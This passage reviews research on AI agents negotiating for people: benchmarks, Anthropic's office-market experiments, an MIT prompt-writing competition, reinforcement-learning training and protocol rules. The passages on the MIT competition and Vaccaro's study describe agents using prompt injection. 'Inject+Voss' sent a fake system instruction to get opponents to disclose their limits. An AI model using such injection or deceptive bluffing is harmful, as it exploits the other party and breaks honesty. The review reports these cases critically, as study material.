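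No model was good at everything. GPT-5 led clearly on price alone but came fourth in the cases with several issues. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in those cases, though its lead was too small to separate it from several other models, and it came eleventh on price. When it negotiated with a copy of itself, the total value of its deals had also been among the lowest. Taking a large share of a deal and finding a valuable deal are different skills, and this ranking measures only the first. A model that takes half of a deal worth 100 gets more than one that takes 60% of a deal worth 50.

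In the cases with several issues, models that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share of the value, and models with a better reputation than their opponents took a slightly smaller share. A difference of one standard deviation in either measure went with a difference of about 2 percentage points in share. Language models judged both the lying and the reputation. The results are correlations, so they don't show that lying caused the gains.

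Zhu and colleagues also set GPT-5 against students. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie. The students were always the sellers, so this result could partly reflect an advantage for buyers in this case. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, roles were assigned at random. The students, who had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, took 53.8%, which is not significantly different from half.

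### Does a good negotiator have to be unfair?

When parties divide several items that they value differently, agents that do well for themselves may or may not also produce good and fair divisions, depending on which other agents they meet.

Suppose people can send either a soft negotiator or a tough one to bargain for them, with these average gains:

| Your negotiator | Against a soft one | Against a tough one |
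|---|---|---|
| Soft | 60 | 30 |
| Tough | 80 | 10 |

If everyone sends a soft negotiator, each person gets 60, but anyone who switches to a tough one gets 80. If half the negotiators are tough, both kinds average 45 and nobody gains by switching. This equilibrium is worse for everyone than if all negotiators were soft, since a pair gains 90 on average instead of 120.

Game theorists call this a meta-game, because each move is the choice of a whole negotiating strategy. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues estimated such a table in a 2025 workshop paper, *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They used games between nine language-model variants, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and several agents that follow simple rules. They found the equilibria and scored the agents at those equilibria on regret, welfare and envy-freeness. Regret is how much a player loses by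 using a given agent instead of the best available one. In the example, an agent that averaged 40 against the half-tough population would have a regret of 5.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best balance of welfare and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit, so fairness did not make an agent easy to exploit, at least in this game. A rigid strategy named Tough revealed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Gradually adding strategic guidance to the prompts reduced blatant mistakes. All the models have since been superseded. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the highest surplus in TERMS-Bench a year later, so the weakness of the Claude models may not have lasted.

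### Language models against other programs

A deal may also fall through after both sides have agreed, if one of them finds a better partner. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market where this can happen, with shippers hiring carriers to move goods. Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time, over at most 12 turns. A matching procedure then assigns each shipper at most one carrier, so that no shipper and carrier who agreed on a price would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

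The main tournament compared nine programs, none of which was a language model. They used hand-written rules, search, optimisation, imitation of a stronger program, or reinforcement learning. The researchers ran it with nine programs on each side and then with only seven on one side, to make shippers or carriers scarce. A carrier's score was the price minus the average price for the route, or zero if it got no work.

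One program, trained by reinforcement learning in isolated one-to-one negotiations, found work as a carrier 62% of the time in the balanced market but only 16% when shippers were scarce. It still averaged $41 per market when they were scarce. A reinforcement learner trained against rivals found work 92% of the time and averaged $36. The simplest rule-based program found work 94% of the time and lost $62.

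For the comparison with language models, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues used nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model competed against three programs on its own side (the simplest rule, an optimiser and an imitator) and faced four programs on the other side. The two sides were therefore equal in number, so the language models never faced scarcity.

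They lost significantly to the optimiser and the imitator in 32 of 36 comparisons and beat them in none. They lost ten comparisons with the simple rule, won four and drew four. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B found work as carriers every time, but lost an average of $113 and $136 respectively. These losses didn't breach their limits, because a carrier was allowed to accept somewhat less than the route's average price.

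Average profit can mislead too. The largest DeepSeek-R1 model answered so slowly on the researchers' single graphics card that it usually ran out of time. As a carrier, it found work in one of 40 markets. It still beat the simple rule significantly, because it averaged almost zero while the rule lost $61. Similarly, the smallest models looked better than the mid-sized ones because they made more illegal moves, so they forfeited more often and lost less money.

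Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters was the clear exception, making a profit as a carrier. As a shipper it averaged $1,264, more than any of its three rivals, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software, and they tried only one prompt per model. Their results describe small and medium open models in that set-up, not the strongest models of 2026.

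### More than two parties

Every study so far in this section looks at contracts between two parties. When there are more than two, a deal may not need everyone's consent, so it can leave someone worse off than before. If three parties decide by majority, a contract that gives them 60, 60 and −10 would win over one that gives each of them 45, because two of the three get more from it, even though its total is 110 instead of 135.

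The voting rule also has a large effect on the deal rate, so the same agents can look poor under one rule and good under another. If each of six parties independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, it passes 53% of the time when all six must accept and 89% of the time when five are enough.

Abdelnabi and colleagues developed an early set of such games for language models in 2023. The parties negotiate over several issues, and each party has its own private scores. Researchers can vary the difficulty and make some parties cooperative, greedy or adversarial. Abdelnabi and colleagues found a large gap between generations of models. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues reproduced the work in 2026 and, according to de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, found that ranking models with these games is less objective than it first appeared.

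### Where the results agree and disagree

Recent large models nearly always close a deal when one is possible and rarely accept less than their own minimum. In TERMS-Bench, every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals. In PieArena's contests between models, the share of agreements that were at least as good as the model's own fallback ranged from 95% for ERNIE-4.5 to 100% for most others. These measures still identify weak models, but strong models score about the same on them and differ instead in how much surplus they gain and how much total value their deals create.

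The studies disagree about whether a language model bargains better than a simple program. In the freight market, model size probably explains much of the result, since the one model that was competitive had 70 billion parameters and the models with 8 billion or fewer did badly. Size can't explain the conflict between the results of TERMS-Bench and Lei's car sales experiment, because Kimi K2.6 was tested in both. It captured 60% of the surplus in TERMS-Bench, against 39% for the best fixed rule, but in Lei's experiment it earned less than a third as much as a fixed rule.

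Differences between the games could explain this reversal. Lei's rule happened to suit the simulated buyers, while the TERMS-Bench rules didn't have that advantage. Zhang and colleagues also ran each model at its highest reasoning setting, if it had one, and asked it in every round to estimate the opponent's hidden traits. Lei's models usually settled in the first round, before the buyer had revealed anything to base an estimate on.

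## Who gains when one side has the stronger model?

A better agent may find trades that help both sides, or it may just take more for its owner. The studies described so far mostly compared models to rank them. A few have looked at how unequal agents affect the people they represent, including two experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### An office market with two grades of agent

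Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods that the company ran in December 2025 with 69 volunteers from its San Francisco staff. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. The answers became the prompt for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, made offers and closed deals on Slack. Nobody could intervene once trading began.

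Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people later met to exchange the goods and money. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants did not learn which run was real, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey about all four.

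Because chance decided who got which model, Anthropic could estimate what the better one was worth:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equal. Researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the effect on the chance of a sale is not quite significant.

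The first two estimates compare each person's results with Opus to their own results with Haiku, so it doesn't matter that some people had better things to sell. The price estimates compare the same item across markets, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so the better model was worth about an eighth of the mean price to either side.

One item was a broken folding bicycle. In a market where Opus represented everyone, the buyer's agent advertised that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another market, where Haiku represented the seller, the same buyer got the bicycle for $38. That $27 difference is ten times the average effect, so the example shows the effect's direction but not its typical size.

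Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 from Opus buyers. Those averages cover different items, which probably explains why the gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item. The same-item estimates also have a weakness, because the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of its $2.68 advantage came from searching rather than bargaining, although the owner benefits either way.

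The two price effects nearly cancel when both sides upgrade. If they are additive, as Anthropic assumes in its calculation, switching both agents from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68 and lowers it by $2.45, a net increase of 23 cents. Each person has a reason to pay for the better agent, even though prices barely change if everyone does.

Some of the extra deals that Opus users made may also have been deals that Haiku users lost, since each item can be sold only once. If better agents mostly created new deals, the real market, where everyone had Opus, should have had more deals than the other three markets. It had 186, and the others averaged 199. One market can't settle the question, but there is no sign here that Opus users' two additional deals were new ones. Some deals also weren't worth much to anyone, such as when one employee's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard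 he already owned.

How people told their agents to bargain made no clear difference. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for that, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which was also not significant. People chose their own instructions instead of being randomly assigned them, so those who chose aggressive bargaining may have differed from the others in other ways.

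### Did people notice?

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint. Satisfaction, rated on another seven-point scale, was 0.22 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

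The sample is too small to support this conclusion. Of the 28 people, 17 preferred the Opus result, and at least 20 would have had to for the result to be statistically significant. A count of 17 is consistent with anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80% of the population preferring the Opus result, so the study could have missed a moderate preference for the better agent.

The fairness averages may also be uninformative because opposite kinds of unfairness can cancel out. Suppose 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller. An Opus agent that charges too much as a seller lowers the average, and one that pays too little as a buyer raises it. The average across all of Opus's deals could stay at 4 even if people noticed every bad price. Comparing Opus's sales to Haiku with Haiku's sales to Opus would be a better test, because unfairness in Opus's favor would lower the ratings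 in the first group and raise them in the second.

People may also have noticed and not cared. The 69 people made 186 deals, so each took part in just over five on average. At roughly $2.50 a deal, having the weaker model cost a person about $14 over the whole market. Someone who got a bicycle they wanted could reasonably rank that market first regardless of the price.

Even so, people in the survey had an unusually good chance to notice the disadvantage, because they saw their results from all four markets side by side. Someone who sends an agent to buy a used car sees only one price and never learns what a better agent would have paid. If people find the disadvantage hard to see when they can compare results directly, this buyer will find it even harder.

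All the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents. They may be more comfortable with AI than most people, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Some asked their agents to be nice because they were trading with colleagues. Random assignment keeps differences between the volunteers from biasing the price comparison, but we can't infer from this experiment how strangers with more at stake would bargain or judge their deals.

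### When the agent misunderstands its owner

The duplicate snowboard was a different kind of failure, because the agent lacked a fact about its owner and better haggling would not have helped. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) separates this problem from bargaining more carefully.

Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each then had an agent trade the book with other people's agents. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, 201 people took part in the experiment. Participants also ranked ten books by interest so that Anthropic could check how accurately the agents represented their tastes. An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs of books.

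Anthropic calls that surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is not far above guessing. Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agents put about 27 in the right order. Guessing would have got about 22 or 23.

To estimate how much this matters for trading, suppose an agent makes only swaps it believes will help, and that each swap moves its owner one place up the ranking if the agent is right and one place down if it is wrong. With 61% accuracy, the average gain is 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 places per swap, compared with a full place for an agent that knew its owner's tastes. The actual loss is probably smaller, because an agent is more likely to confuse two books its owner likes about equally, and those mistakes matter little. Better bargaining can't correct this kind of error, because an agent that wrongly thinks Ada prefers thrillers to history will use its skill to get her a thriller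 sooner.

That fits what Anthropic found in a market where agents traded for their owners. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because they didn't know enough about their owners.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. Realtid reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless and half were told to also make sure that everybody got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while agents upgraded from Haiku to Opus did better by six times as much, or about 0.12. This supports the result about instructions in *Project Deal*, where people had chosen their own instructions.

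Instructions can matter more than this, though. In Liang and Xu's negotiations over quantity and payment, how patient an agent was instructed to be affected who got the surplus more than any other single factor. Patience affects how long an agent holds out for a better offer, whereas a ruthless agent still has to accept the available swap if there is no better one.

### A larger total and a smaller share

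Neither of Anthropic's published comparisons shows whether the pair as a whole gains when one side's agent improves. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using more than 5,000 games and more than 30 models. In the three types of game, agents divided items, bargained over a treaty, or decided together which projects to fund from a shared budget. The researchers varied the agents' capability and number (up to ten), and how strongly their interests conflicted. They measured capability by LMArena rating, which is based on people's votes between answers from two anonymous chatbots, and by how much text a model could use for reasoning.

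More capable agents realised more of the available value together, but they also took more surplus from weaker agents. These findings may look contradictory, but Ada and Ben's negotiation over price and delivery date shows how both can be true. Ada cares mostly about the price and Ben mostly about the date. Suppose two mediocre agents would settle halfway on both issues, and Ada then replaces hers with a stronger one:

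| Contract | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Ada's price, Ben's date | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Ada's price, date halfway | 90 | 40 | 130 |

A stronger agent that saw the trade and sought nothing more would reach the second contract, which leaves both people better off. An agent that got Ada her price but gave up only half of the date would reach the third. The total would still rise from 100 to 130, but Ben would have 10 points less than if both agents had been mediocre.

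How far Ada's agent can push before Ben loses from the upgrade is easy to work out. Let x be how far the date moves from Ben's wish to Ada's, from 0 to 1, with the price fixed at what Ada wants. Then

Ada gets 80 + 20x, Ben gets 80(1 − x), and the total is 160 − 60x.

Ben gets more than his original 50 points only when x is below 3/8. When x is between 3/8 and 1, he gets less than before, but the total is still above 100. All of these contracts are also Pareto-efficient, so a researcher who measured only efficiency would see an improvement and miss Ben's loss. Ben would have no reason to refuse, since he gets nothing without a deal.

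Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that the crossover from fair to exploitative play occurs among existing frontier models. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee that everyone does better. When the models differed in capability, results were more stable in the treaty game than in the other two. That can't be only because treaties protect the weaker side by binding everyone to the same terms, since a jointly funded budget is usually shared too.

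Letting agents reason more did not reliably improve their bargaining. This is compatible with the earlier finding that agents accept fewer deals below their minimum when they reason, because strong models rarely make that mistake anyway.

### Stronger at what?

So far "stronger" has meant higher on a general ranking, or the larger of two models from one company. This predicts who gains when Opus negotiates with Haiku, but it's less reliable when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu found that which company made each model predicted who would gain surplus more reliably than which model was more capable. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger agent in *Project Deal*, was among the weakest on price alone in PieArena. The people who had an advantage in Anthropic's office because Opus represented them might therefore have been at a disadvantage in a market open to every company's models.

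Training for the task can also outweigh size. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model, with 30 billion parameters, that learned to bargain through practice, with its profits as the reward. In test negotiations, it extracted more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode. The larger models had no such practice, and the tests used the kind of negotiation the mid-sized model had trained for, so the result doesn't show that it bargains better in general.

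Specialisation would still matter in practice. A company that rents out thousands of flats negotiates much the same lease every day and could afford to train an agent for it. A tenant who negotiates one lease every few years would more likely use a general chatbot. The landlord's agent could still negotiate the better deal, even if the tenant's model ranked higher on every public leaderboard.

### What does an agent owe the other side?

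An agent has a clear duty to the person it represents, but it is less clear whether it also owes anything to the person on the other side. Anthropic seems to be working on this question. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the company's thinking, that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* relays that the company is examining what it calls "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. Anthropic declined to comment, so these details rest on anonymous sources.

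One idea is a signed document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Realtid compares to a power of attorney. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. According to Realtid, Anthropic notes in its own report on the book market that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Agents might need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether they have understood their client.

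Most of this protects the client. A signed mandate would also help the other side, who could check that the agent has authority to make a deal, but it wouldn't specify how good the deal must be for them. The frameworks that would settle such matters don't exist yet, as Anthropic wrote in April.

The duty not to sabotage the other person's agent is the easiest to defend. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over contracts such as employment agreements and leases. In one of them, NDTV Profit reports, an agent tried to get confidential information out of its opponent by prompt injection, which means inserting text that the other model will treat as an instruction. This is like tricking the other side's lawyer into handing over the client's file, which few people would excuse as hard bargaining.

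Lying is harder to judge. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but under the commentary, a statement about what a client would settle for ordinarily doesn't count as a statement of material fact. An agent held to the same standard could claim that its buyer won't go above $50 when the limit is $100, but it couldn't claim that a broken bicycle works. A stricter standard would put the agent's user at a disadvantage against people whose agents still bluff.

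An agent can bargain better than a weak opponent without lying. The usual argument against asking it to hold back is that it would be giving away its client's money. It also generally can't see the other side's limit, so it can't work out an equal split. And the other person agreed to the price and was free to refuse it or find a better agent. This last argument is weaker if people can't tell that their agent is doing badly, because they then have no reason to replace it. The survey in *Project Deal* is weak evidence on whether people can tell, since it covered only 28 people.

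Consideration for the other side may also require little sacrifice. In the book market, an agent's owner lost only 0.02 points on average from it, although NDTV Profit reports that cooperative agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that everyone would get one. In Ada and Ben's negotiation, Ada loses 10 points if she leaves Ben his delivery date, while Ben gains 40.

If Ada and Ben expected to have the stronger agent equally often, both would want a rule that gave each of them 80 every time. Without the rule, each would get 90 half the time and 40 the other half, which averages 65. But if Ada always has the stronger agent, she gets 90 without the rule and 80 with it, so she has no self-interested reason to accept it.

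The argument for mutual restraint is therefore weakest where the inequality lasts longest. Vaccaro thinks agents could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative, or could widen the gap if the best agents go mainly to those with the most money. A marketplace could prevent that among its own users by giving both sides the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its four markets. That wouldn't help a tenant who negotiates outside such a marketplace with a landlord who brings their own agent.

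## Can instructions, training or rules improve the deals?

A tenant whose landlord has a better agent could rewrite their own agent's instructions or use a model trained to bargain. The marketplace where the two agents meet could also set rules and enforce them with a program outside both models. Any of these changes might increase one side's gain, the combined gain or the fairness of the deal, but improving one can worsen another.

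### A contest between prompts

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 120,000 negotiations between the agents of 253 entrants. The later journal version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions.

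Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale involved only price, while the other two negotiations involved several issues. The organisers ranked the agents on how much they gained, how much the pair gained, what impression they left on the other agent and how few turns they needed.

To study bargaining style, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). The warmth score reflects manner more than generosity. For example, a prompt called "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and 25 for dominance, even though it told the agent to offer $0 for a table while thanking the other side profusely and praising its reasoning.

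Vaccaro and colleagues then fitted a line to each outcome:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance

For the chance of a deal they used the logistic version, which keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. Their estimates imply the following for a prompt with a dominance score of 50:

| Outcome | Warmth 0 | Warmth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal, price only | 55% | 73% |
| Chance of a deal, several issues | 57% | 73% |
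| Joint points, all negotiations over several issues | 2,894 | 3,441 |
| Joint points, completed deals only | 4,290 | 4,291 |
| Own points, all negotiations over several issues | 1,213 | 1,472 |
| Own points, completed deals only | 1,825 | 1,764 |

(The estimates for own points use half as many observations, so they are not directly comparable with the joint points.)

Warm agents did better because they closed more deals. In completed deals, they gained about 3% less than cold agents, and the two sides' combined gain was no higher. Joint points barely varied between completed deals, with a standard deviation of about 87, so the competition provides little evidence about whether instructions help agents find better trades. When price was the only issue, neither warmth nor dominance had a significant effect on an agent's own gain.

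In completed deals over several issues, raising an agent's dominance from 0 to 100 was associated with about 41 more points for that agent and 11 fewer for the pair, both small effects. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse. In the 2025 regressions, however, low warmth predicts failed negotiations, and dominance makes no difference.

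These results are correlations because entrants chose their own prompts, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. The paper's example of a prompt with no warmth and no dominance is "Be the worst negotiator possible." Entries like that lower the average for cold agents even if coldness itself is harmless.

The overall winner, NegoMate, planned before negotiating by assessing its role, the importance of each issue, its price range and walk-away point, the other side's likely priorities and its possible strategies. It reached a deal 81% of the time, compared with about 68% for all agents, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for its own gain. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gain, probably because it closed so many deals. Planning seems to have helped more here than Cosentino and colleagues' template, which made agents state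 their trades, but one winning entry is weak evidence.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection. It sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, ranging from the opponent's opening offer to its best and final one. Inject+Voss promised that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible." This helped only the agent's owner, and the agent ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on opponents.

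### Why did instructions matter less in Anthropic's market?

In *Project Deal*, aggressive instructions changed prices by only about a dollar. This may be consistent with the MIT result, because Anthropic's price comparison covers completed sales, and bargaining style also made little difference to completed deals in the MIT competition. A 3% difference in the $20 average price would be 60 cents, which is far too small to detect with 186 deals.

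In the MIT negotiations, warmth mostly affected whether agents reached a deal at all, and the choice of model, GPT-4o-mini, may explain much of that effect. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini was the only model that often failed to close possible deals. Warmth can't add many deals for a model that already closes nearly all of them. Anthropic's agents could also try another colleague when a negotiation failed, whereas each MIT negotiation had only one possible partner.

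The range of instructions also differed. Some of Anthropic's volunteers asked their agents to be nice to colleagues. One MIT entrant wrote a prompt called "The Art of the Deal", which told the agent to lie, make threats and attack the other side personally. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from this agent. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's article that warmth may matter less when the other side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the agent treats it badly.

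An agent can probably make demanding offers politely and still close most of its deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament of five models, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its limit as a seller, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It still had the highest deal rate among sellers, 95.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but had the lowest deal rate among buyers, 86.4%.

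Neither the MIT competition nor *Project Deal* shows that instructions make deals fairer. A warm agent leaves slightly more for its opponent, but that is fairer only if the opponent would otherwise have received too little.

### Training a model to haggle

In an earlier paper, *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu and colleagues (2023) improved negotiators without changing the models. They had models bargain with each other, used a critic to help select strong negotiations, and put those in the prompt as examples. Bergemann and colleagues argue that the model's existing reasoning ability limits what such methods can achieve.

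They trained two versions of Qwen3 instead, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to haggle over a single price. With b, s and p again standing for the buyer's limit, the seller's limit and the price, the two sides' utilities are:

| Outcome | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Deal within own limit | b − p | p − s |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Deal beyond own limit | −∞ | −∞ |

The infinite penalty means that no amount of profit elsewhere makes up for one breach.

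The first stage of training was imitation. DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with itself, and the Qwen models learned to reproduce each turn from the turns before it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, they bargained against GPT-4.1. A model played each scenario eight times, and the training made its moves more likely if that attempt scored above the average of the eight and less likely if it scored below. The score was

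R = 0.5F + 0.5E + 0.5C + S

F is the share of messages that contain a readable command, and E is the share of those commands that run. C measures consistency, for example whether the model accepted terms worse than ones it had rejected earlier. S is the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal.

This score omits the infinite penalty. Suppose a seller needs at least 100 and the buyer can pay only 60. S is zero whether the seller walks away or sells for 60 and loses 40, so the score does not directly favor walking away.

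These are results against GPT-4.1 when a worthwhile deal was possible. The last column is the deal rate multiplied by the share in completed deals:

| Model and stage | Deal rate | Share of surplus in deals | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer, before training | 53.5% | 22.4% | 12% |
| 8B buyer, after imitation | 69.8% | 40.8% | 28% |
| 8B buyer, after reinforcement learning | unclear | 20.4% | at most 20% |
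| 14B seller, before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% |
| 14B seller, after imitation | 49.3% | 51–68% | 25–34% |
| 14B seller, after reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% |

(The 51–68% range covers both model sizes, both test opponents and all price levels. The deal rate for the 8B buyer after reinforcement learning is unclear because the paper gives 69.8% and calls this a return to the level before training, which was 53.5%.)

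Imitation helped both the 8B buyer and the pair as a whole, because more worthwhile deals went through. It made the 14B seller demand so much that it lost half its deals, which lowered both its own average gain and the joint gain. Reinforcement learning restored the deals but reversed the improvement in their terms. After both stages, most measures were within two percentage points of where they had started.

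Bergemann and colleagues blame the score, because only a deal can earn a positive S. This explanation fits the 14B seller, whose overall share rose when it started closing deals again, but not the 8B buyer, whose overall share would have fallen from 28% to 20% even if it had closed every deal. A model that was successfully maximising S would have kept its earlier behaviour.

The rest of the score may have caused this by favouring quick, undemanding deals. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points depend on formatting and consistency, which may be easier to get right in a short negotiation, and negotiations that grew too long for the training system scored zero. Training again with a different weighting would test this explanation.

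Breaches followed a similar pattern. When no price suited both sides, the 8B seller still made a deal in 4% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1. Imitation reduced the rate to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it back to 4%. The rate rose to 6.5% against o3-mini, which was not used as an opponent in training. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for breaches but have not tested it.

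Reinforcement learning can work better than this, as the 30-billion-parameter model that outbargained GPT-5.4 shows.

### Creating value or claiming it

In a game about one price, the only way to create value is to close a worthwhile deal, so these experiments can't show whether a model trained on its own payoff would learn to trade across issues. Bergemann and colleagues leave that question for future work.

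Ada and Ben's negotiation suggests what such a model would learn. Once Ada has her price, moving the date a fraction x of the way toward the one she wants gives her 80 + 20x points and Ben 80(1 − x), as before. Her payoff is highest when x is 1, which leaves Ben with nothing. A model trained to maximize her payoff would learn to give Ben his date only if its opponents refused to sign otherwise. If those opponents were as accommodating as many current models, it would learn to take both the price and the date.

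A small change to the reward would alter this. Suppose the model also receives a fraction λ of Ben's gain:

reward = 80 + 20x + 80λ(1 − x)

Each step toward Ada's date now adds 20 and subtracts 80λ, so the best choice is to let Ben have his date whenever λ is above 1/4. The model could therefore make this choice while giving Ben's interests less weight than Ada's.

This would raise the joint gain and give each side 80 points, but Ada would get less than the 100 that a purely selfish agent might win for her. A company that sells agents to people like Ada has little commercial reason to train its agents this way.

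Some researchers have tried to improve fairness more directly. According to Bergemann and colleagues, a 2024 project called AgreeMate fine-tuned Llama models on artificial negotiations and improved both fairness and the agreement rate. Others have fine-tuned models on people's judgements of fairness instead of a payoff.

### Rules outside the model

In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which self-interested people produce a good outcome. A standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can't lower the price they pay by bidding less than the item is worth to them, and they might miss the chance to buy it for less than that. If they bid more, they might have to pay more than it's worth to them. Their best strategy is therefore to bid what the item is worth to them.

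*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026) proposes rules of this kind for A2A, a protocol from Google that lets agents with different owners exchange messages. A2A specifies how messages travel but doesn't check whether the offers in them make sense. Under the proposal, a program between the agents would check each message. Offers must come in turn, the shares of an issue can't add up to more than the whole, and nobody may move the deadline. If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender. If an offer is merely suspicious, such as one worse for the sender than its previous offer, the program forwards it with a note.

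The researchers tested this on the two-issue game from the first section, in which an even split yields 300 points and a full trade yields 400. Two small Llama models each bargained against a copy of themselves, 30 times per condition. These are the average totals in completed deals, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 301 (41) | 304 (37) |
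| Fixed message formats, no checking | 303 (61) | 334 (26) |
| Fixed message formats with checking | 313 (33) | 331 (23) |

In free conversation, the models did about as well as an even split. Fixed formats helped Scout capture roughly a third of the remaining gain, but the differences for the 8B model could be chance. Adding the checker did not clearly improve the average for either model. It made the 8B model's results more consistent, but the change in Scout's consistency is small enough to be chance. The paper doesn't report how much each side gained, so we can't tell whether the rules made the deals fairer.

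The auction test had three bidders, who valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The bidder who valued it most won every time with both models. Scout always bid 90, but the 8B model did so in only one of 30 trials and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The researchers conclude that a rule that makes honesty the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a model will be honest.

That is true, but the wrong bids cost nothing here. If the other bidders bid their true values, anyone who bids above 65 wins and pays 65. The mistake would matter against a rival who bid 95, because someone who bid 100 would then pay 95 for something worth 90.

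The researchers also planned to check for envy when three agents divided five tasks, but the agents reached an agreement in one of 24 trials, and a flaw in the code would have made the prompts the same in every condition. Using such rules to make divisions fairer is therefore still a proposal, as is the A2A extension itself. The researchers have not tested the rules with two different models bargaining against each other.

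One useful rule that needs no economic theory is to have a program that knows the owner's limit block any acceptance beyond it. This would prevent the breaches that training failed to eliminate in the 8B Qwen seller. Manipulation is harder to stop, because the program can't detect a misleading argument in a correctly formatted message and so could miss an attack like Inject+Voss. Banning free text would stop that attack, but it would also prevent agents from explaining their preferences. Such rules also can't guarantee every worthwhile trade, because Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some may be lost when limits are private.

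### When the agent has the wrong preferences

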